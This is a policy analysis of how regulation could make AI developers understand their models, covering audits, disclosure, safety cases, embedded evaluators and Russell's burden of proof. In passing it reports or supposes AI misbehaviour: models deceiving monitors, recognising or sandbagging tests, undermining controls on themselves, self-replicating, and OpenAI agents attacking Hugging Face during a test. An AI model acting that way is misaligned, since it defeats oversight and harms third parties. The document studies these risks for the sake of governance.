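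In the full model, audits always encourage explainability if explainability does not affect how well audits work. If explainability makes audits much more effective, firms may deliberately obscure their algorithms, and Lambin and Raizonville conclude that having no audits could then be better. If auditors can detect nothing in an ordinary algorithm, firms invest neither in explainability nor in preventing misconduct.

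Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can also either encourage or discourage explainability. A regulator may reward explainable firms with fewer audits because they are more likely to behave well. Or it may audit them more because it is more likely to find misconduct, which Lambin and Raizonville call "regulatory opportunism".

The economic model is simple. It has one firm with fixed revenue, so the firm cannot win customers by being more trustworthy. It also assumes that someone can measure explainability on a scale. But the unfavourable case seems relevant to frontier AI, because evaluators want access to an AI system's internals so that they can find more faults. A developer might respond by neglecting interpretability or by choosing a design that makes it harder.

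Lambin and Raizonville suggest a minimum standard of explainability for such cases, though they acknowledge that one would be hard to define and measure. They also note, without modelling it, that requiring firms to prove their innocence would give them a much stronger incentive to make their systems explainable. Drug approval already puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. If AI developers had to support specific claims about a model before releasing it, an opaque model would weaken their case.

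### Small developers and relocation

Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. A requirement that costs $20 million per model takes 0.2% of a $10 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one. In Rogers's study of medical devices, smaller companies with less regulatory experience accounted for the largest increases in innovation when the FDA relaxed its rules, which suggests that strict rules had held them back the most.

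Exempting small developers is a partial answer, and existing laws already focus on the largest ones. But a small company could still build a dangerous model, and many small companies build products on larger developers' models, whose training they did not control and could not explain. The law would have to put the duty on the original developer and require that developer to share the relevant findings with these companies, which would then benefit from research they could not afford themselves.

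Companies might also move abroad. Grabowski and colleagues found that after 1962, American companies introduced a growing share of their discoveries in Britain before the United States, or only in Britain. They also did more of their research abroad in the 1970s. But the FDA's rules applied to any drug sold in the United States, so companies could not escape them by moving a laboratory. An AI rule that applied to models sold in a large market would be similarly hard to escape, while one that applied only to training within a country would give developers a good reason to train elsewhere.

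### Rivalry with China

Rivalry between countries is a more serious objection, since a government may care about its rival's abilities even if the rival sells nothing in its market. In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists warns that if interpretability research does not speed up, policymakers may have to choose between using powerful models that nobody understands and falling behind. It recommends more research funding and a preference for interpretable AI in government purchasing.

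A requirement would help China more if it delayed training than if it delayed only public release. If American developers were six months ahead and had to wait three months before training each new generation, they would lose their lead after two generations, unless China adopted a similar rule. If they had to wait only before a public release, they could keep training at full speed, and the government could allow military and intelligence agencies to use a model before its release. Chinese companies that sold their models in the United States would have to wait too, though a rule would be hard to enforce against models that anyone can download.

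The usual reply is that understanding has commercial and military value of its own. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI predicted that leaders would not adopt unreliable or unpredictable AI systems and that the public would not support them. Since then, companies and governments have widely adopted opaque models, so customers evidently do not insist on understanding for most purposes. They may insist on it when mistakes are very harmful. Rudin says 2HELPS2B could be used in critical care only because people can understand it. Regulatory approval can also increase demand by reassuring buyers, as some defenders of the FDA argue.

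Understanding their models might also help developers make better products. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to help them correct outdated facts, remove secrets that a model has memorised, and block prompts that get around its safeguards, all with less damage to the model's other abilities. If that is right, a requirement would burden developers less than its critics fear, because they would want to do much of the work anyway. But they would choose to study faults that customers notice, such as answering in the wrong language, and would have much less commercial reason to investigate rare deception that no customer would see.

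## What forms could a rule take, and who favours each?

None of the main proposals would require a developer to explain a whole model. The lightest would require developers to disclose how they use interpretability, and the strictest would keep a model off the market until its developer had shown that it met specified safety criteria. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both came to support mandatory testing, but neither called for developers to be required to understand their models.

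### Disclosing how developers use interpretability

Amodei made the best-known argument against a mandate in 2025. He hoped that interpretability would one day work like a brain scan for AI models, but thought the practice so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wanted governments to make companies publish their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought this would let companies learn from each other and show everyone which companies behaved more responsibly.

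In the same essay he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI works. He proposed using export controls on chips to gain time. If they gave the United States a lead of a year or two over China, it could use part of that lead to make interpretability more reliable.

Disclosure would place very little burden on developers, but it would reveal only what they already know, and a company that never looks inside its models could comply by saying so. Amodei expects concern for reputation to push companies further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and reputational pressure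 probably works best for practices that outsiders can easily recognise as good.

A disclosure rule would be more useful if developers had to answer precise questions, such as whether they had trained a model on their interpretability results and how many times they had changed its training because of those results. In a 2025 essay, Amodei advises against training on the results and against changing the training too often in response to them. The answers would help an outsider judge how far to trust a result that shows no problems.

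Amodei's objection is still a good argument against writing a particular method into law. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds evidence from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He says that when the company committed itself to a fixed list of requirements, unimportant ones were likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, and the list was likely to miss serious risks. Legislatures correct statutes much more slowly than a company can rewrite its policy. The objection is weaker against a law that requires developers to investigate why their models work and lets a regulator update the methods.

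### Duties to gather evidence

Casper and colleagues defend process regulation, which governs how developers go about their work, and distinguish it from substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to delay a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

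The paper lists 15 goals for such rules. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, document how they intend them to behave, assess the risks, commission an outside assessment, monitor models after release and report incidents. They would also have to document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures. The authorities would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. By the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals by February 2025. The United States had adopted one, a government AI safety institute, though some states have since passed laws that cover others.

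None of the 15 goals requires a developer to find out why its model behaves as it does, and behavioural evaluations would satisfy all of them. The goal most likely to encourage understanding is to let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, which none of the seven jurisdictions in the comparison had adopted. Suppose a model deceives its monitors and causes serious harm, and its developer had never examined its internals, while two competitors examined their own models' internals before every release. The victims could argue that a careful developer would have done the same. Good practice at one company would then put pressure on the others, without the law having to specify a method.

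Developers may object that so much documentation is a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that it is far less of a burden than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do some of the most expensive parts, such as risk assessments. Another worry is that the evidence will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, and that a democracy should not be protected from information about the products it uses.

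That is a good answer in principle, but developers will still act on the worry. A company that expects its findings to be used against it has a reason to write a thin report, just as the polluters in Wagner's study had a reason not to test. A duty to document therefore needs a minimum standard for the underlying investigation.

### Justifying the assumptions behind safety tests

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a way to expose weak investigations. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They start from the fact that a test of a dangerous ability shows little by itself. To conclude from a failed test that a model is safe, a developer has to assume at least three things:

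1. The evaluators have thought of every important way in which the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous task it stands for.
3. The evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can.

If the three are independent, a developer that wants to be 95% sure of all of them has to be about 98% sure of each.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for predicting what future models will be able to do. One is that a warning sign will appear well before the danger does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model first shows a warning sign after 10^26 training operations and becomes dangerous after three times as many. A developer that tests the model every time the number of operations doubles will see the sign in time, but one that tests only at every tenfold increase could miss it.

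Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications. If the experts found them inadequate for a high-risk system, development would have to stop. Barnett and Thiergart think some of the assumptions could be justified for misuse by criminals, because evaluators can work out what a human attacker would need. They see no current way to justify them for a model that acts by itself, because it might find a route to harm that nobody had considered, or deliberately do badly on a test.

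Applied strictly, the rule would halt development of the most capable models until someone had better evidence. A critic could fairly call that a ban in the form of a reporting duty. Barnett and Thiergart accept this consequence, and would keep the tests because they can reveal danger, but would not let developers cite them as proof of safety. A government unwilling to halt development could still require the list and the review. Reviewers might then point out that a model's good record is evidence of safety only if the model didn't recognise the tests, which a developer has little reason to emphasise.

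This type of review leads naturally to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer chooses the argument, and the regulator decides whether it is good enough. Barnett and Thiergart do not discuss interpretability, but evidence from a model's internals could support their third assumption. For example, researchers could show that the model does no better when they suppress its internal pattern for recognising tests.

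A regulator could give credit for such evidence, as the FDA does when it accepts a known mechanism in place of a second trial. For instance, it might require people to review 5% of a model's riskier actions if the developer had only behavioural evidence, but 1% if the developer also had good evidence from the model's internals. If each percentage point of review cost $50 million a year, the credit would be worth $200 million a year, and the developer could justify spending up to that much to earn it. The credit should depend on how many planted faults the developer's methods find, because otherwise it would reward convincing explanations that may be wrong.

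### Outside assessors with access to internals

Outside assessors have usually had to judge a model by its outputs. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let METR message the finished model and a "railfree" version, read the models' raw written reasoning, and see answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR's list of what it received does not include the model's activations. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve what METR published.

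Apollo Research supports its case for access throughout development by pointing to July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

The incident also helped persuade Amodei to commit Anthropic to "embedded evaluators" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). These outsiders would have ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

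OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors that the company engaged in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

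One of Apollo's four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to do this. It concerns causes, and is probably the closest that any arrangement made in 2026 comes to a request for understanding. A good answer might identify the part of training responsible, but OpenAI could then fix the problem without learning the mechanism inside the model.

Apollo may not be able to answer. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly by enough to prevent a definite finding. Apollo had secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work, which matters because "we found nothing" tells readers little unless they know what the assessors were unable to examine. But disclosure cannot supply the missing evidence, so a law would have to set a minimum level of access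 that the company could not reduce.

Every outsider with deep access is another person who might leak secrets or help someone steal a model, so developers can reasonably object to granting it. But they already accept that risk with their own employees, and they can manage it in similar ways. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and a secure environment on its premises. Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators to maintain security in proportion to their access.

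### Russell's burden of proof

Russell would go furthest, by requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before selling them. He told the Senate that this duty already applies to nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. Since nobody could yet write a criterion for the gravest risks from AI, he proposed starting with plainly unacceptable behaviour, such as a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, giving guidance on biological weapons or defaming real people.

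A system that did any of these things would come off the market immediately, and its provider might also be fined. Providers would need a proven way to shut down every copy of a system, and would have to use it if, for example, the system began to replicate. A provider could not defend itself by saying it did not know why the system had misbehaved. Russell describes these requirements as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

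How much developers would have to learn about their models under such a rule depends on what the regulator accepts as proof. Suppose it accepted 1,000 tests in which a model never tried to break into another computer. Even if the tests were just like real use, they would show with 95% confidence only that the model would try this in fewer than about 0.3% of cases. At a million uses a day, that could still mean 3,000 attempted break-ins daily. Showing with the same confidence that there would be fewer than one a day on average would take about three million tests. If the regulator wanted that much assurance about a model that may recognise tests, developers would have a strong reason to find out what produces the behaviour, but they would have almost none if 1,000 tests were enough.

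No developer could currently offer such strong proof for a general-purpose model, so a demanding version of the rule would in effect be a ban. Russell accepts that ("so be it"), but he also expects the rule to make developers do more research on predictable and controllable AI. The history of car emissions partly supports him, but carmakers had a promising device to develop, and the regulator was willing to use its penalty. A government may well hesitate to withdraw a model that many businesses depend on. It could start with one or two of the behaviours Russell lists and use penalties short of withdrawal, such as limits on what the model may do unsupervised.

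Russell's rule could lead developers to replace opaque models instead of understanding them, and he would probably be happy with that. He lists four approaches to building AI that is safe by design: systems that learn what people want, systems confined to provably sound reasoning, systems made of well-defined components, and mathematical proof that software is correct. None of them is a way to explain the language models that companies already have.

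A rule about sale or deployment would also leave a large gap, because models can do harm during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face crossed one of Russell's lines during a test, when no customer was using them. To cover such cases, the duty would have to apply before a developer gave a model the tools and internet access to do harm, even inside the company.

### What the companies proposed in 2026

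In late 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented outside assessment as a way to check a developer's safety claims and guard against blind spots. The company went further on 2 June 2026 by publishing a blueprint for a federal law with mandatory government evaluations. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Anthropic released its framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, together with Amodei's June essay.

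| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the most capable models | A government body before release, and outside auditors every year | An independent evaluator, and perhaps eventually a government agency |
| Can the government stop a release? | No, it can only recommend changes | Yes, under some of the options listed |
| What happens if an evaluation is not finished? | After a deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty | The agency may seek fines or a ban on releasing further models |
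| Must the developer explain the model's internal workings? | No | No |

The government body in OpenAI's plan is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Khan points out that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate, and that the deadline would make the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. US drug law had the same weakness between 1938 and 1962. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also questions why the audits and other assessments should depend on private firms, most of which do not exist yet. She argues that with only about five frontier developers, government staff might be able to do the work sooner and more independently.

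OpenAI wants developers to explain why any remaining risks are acceptable, which is close to asking for a safety case. But a developer could base that explanation entirely on tests and safeguards.

Anthropic's framework is stricter but no closer to requiring developers to understand their models. Amodei's essay compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can fly. He explains that he previously supported only transparency rules because it was unclear what form the risks would take, and that models such as Claude Mythos Preview, with its hacking abilities, have since made this clear. Neither the essay nor the framework mentions interpretability, although in 2025 he expected a "brain scan" to become a key part of testing the most capable models.

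The framework might indirectly allow for interpretability. An evaluator would get the full risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The agency could act if the evaluator had too little access for "a high-integrity evaluation". An evaluator that suspected a model was recognising its tests could argue that it needed access to the model's activations, but the agency would have to agree.

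In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it", but none of the five principles would explicitly require developers to look. Embedded evaluators are the most likely route to that, since evaluators with an employee's access could have the tools for examining a model's internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the outlook of Amodei's introduction an "operational excellence" theory, in which AI turns out well if everyone does their job, and complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If careful work is not enough, a law that checks how carefully companies work will not address the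 problem.

Some critics object to companies writing such proposals at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is likely to produce terrible outcomes, but asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. This concern is particularly relevant to a requirement that developers understand their models, because Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and a law based on its methods could burden its rivals. Anthropic has not asked for such a law, which weakens the concern somewhat.

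The risk may be greater in the technical standards than in the statute. Khan warns that if industry writes the benchmarks behind a neutral law, the result is in effect an industry regime. Regulators need the companies' expertise, so she recommends published methods, independent validation and having the public body write the final version. The same safeguards would suit a standard for explanations, which would have to tighten as models became more capable, as Hubinger proposed.

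### Paying for understanding instead

Governments could also pay for understanding without requiring it. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests funding interpretability research through grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if someone develops it). Amodei says much of this research does not need huge amounts of computing power, so universities could do much of it.

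A prize needs a measurable target, and auditing games, in which researchers look for faults planted in models, could supply one. The government might offer $50 million for the first method that finds 90% of the planted faults with few false alarms, and keep the faults secret until the contest ends. Unlike with a grant, it would pay only if someone succeeded. However, researchers might get better at finding planted faults without getting better at finding natural ones.

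Government purchasing could directly reward developers for understanding their models. The memo proposes that agencies count a lack of understanding as a cost when they compare bids for important uses. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $12 million. If the agency expects unexplained failures to cost it $3 million with the first and $500,000 with the second, the interpretable system is cheaper overall, at $12.5 million against $13 million. The agency would have to estimate how much each developer's understanding reduces the risk, which nobody can yet do reliably. The memo suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US technical standards, could develop ways to measure this.

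Subsidies and government purchasing avoid the main danger of a mandate, that of forcing every developer to use a method that turns out to be poor. They are also easier to reverse. But a developer can ignore a prize or decline a government contract, and is most likely to do so if it suspects that an investigation would find something expensive to fix. Drug companies tested drugs for effects on the hERG channel because publicly useful science had identified the danger and regulators then expected the test. Public money could help AI researchers identify dangers sooner, but it would not make a reluctant developer test for them.

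Researchers outside the companies also need access to the models they are trying to explain. The memo recommends agreements under which government agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups look for security weaknesses together and study their causes. The agreements would give researchers real faults in current models to work on. Companies could decline to sign, so a government that wanted access to every frontier model would have to require it by law.
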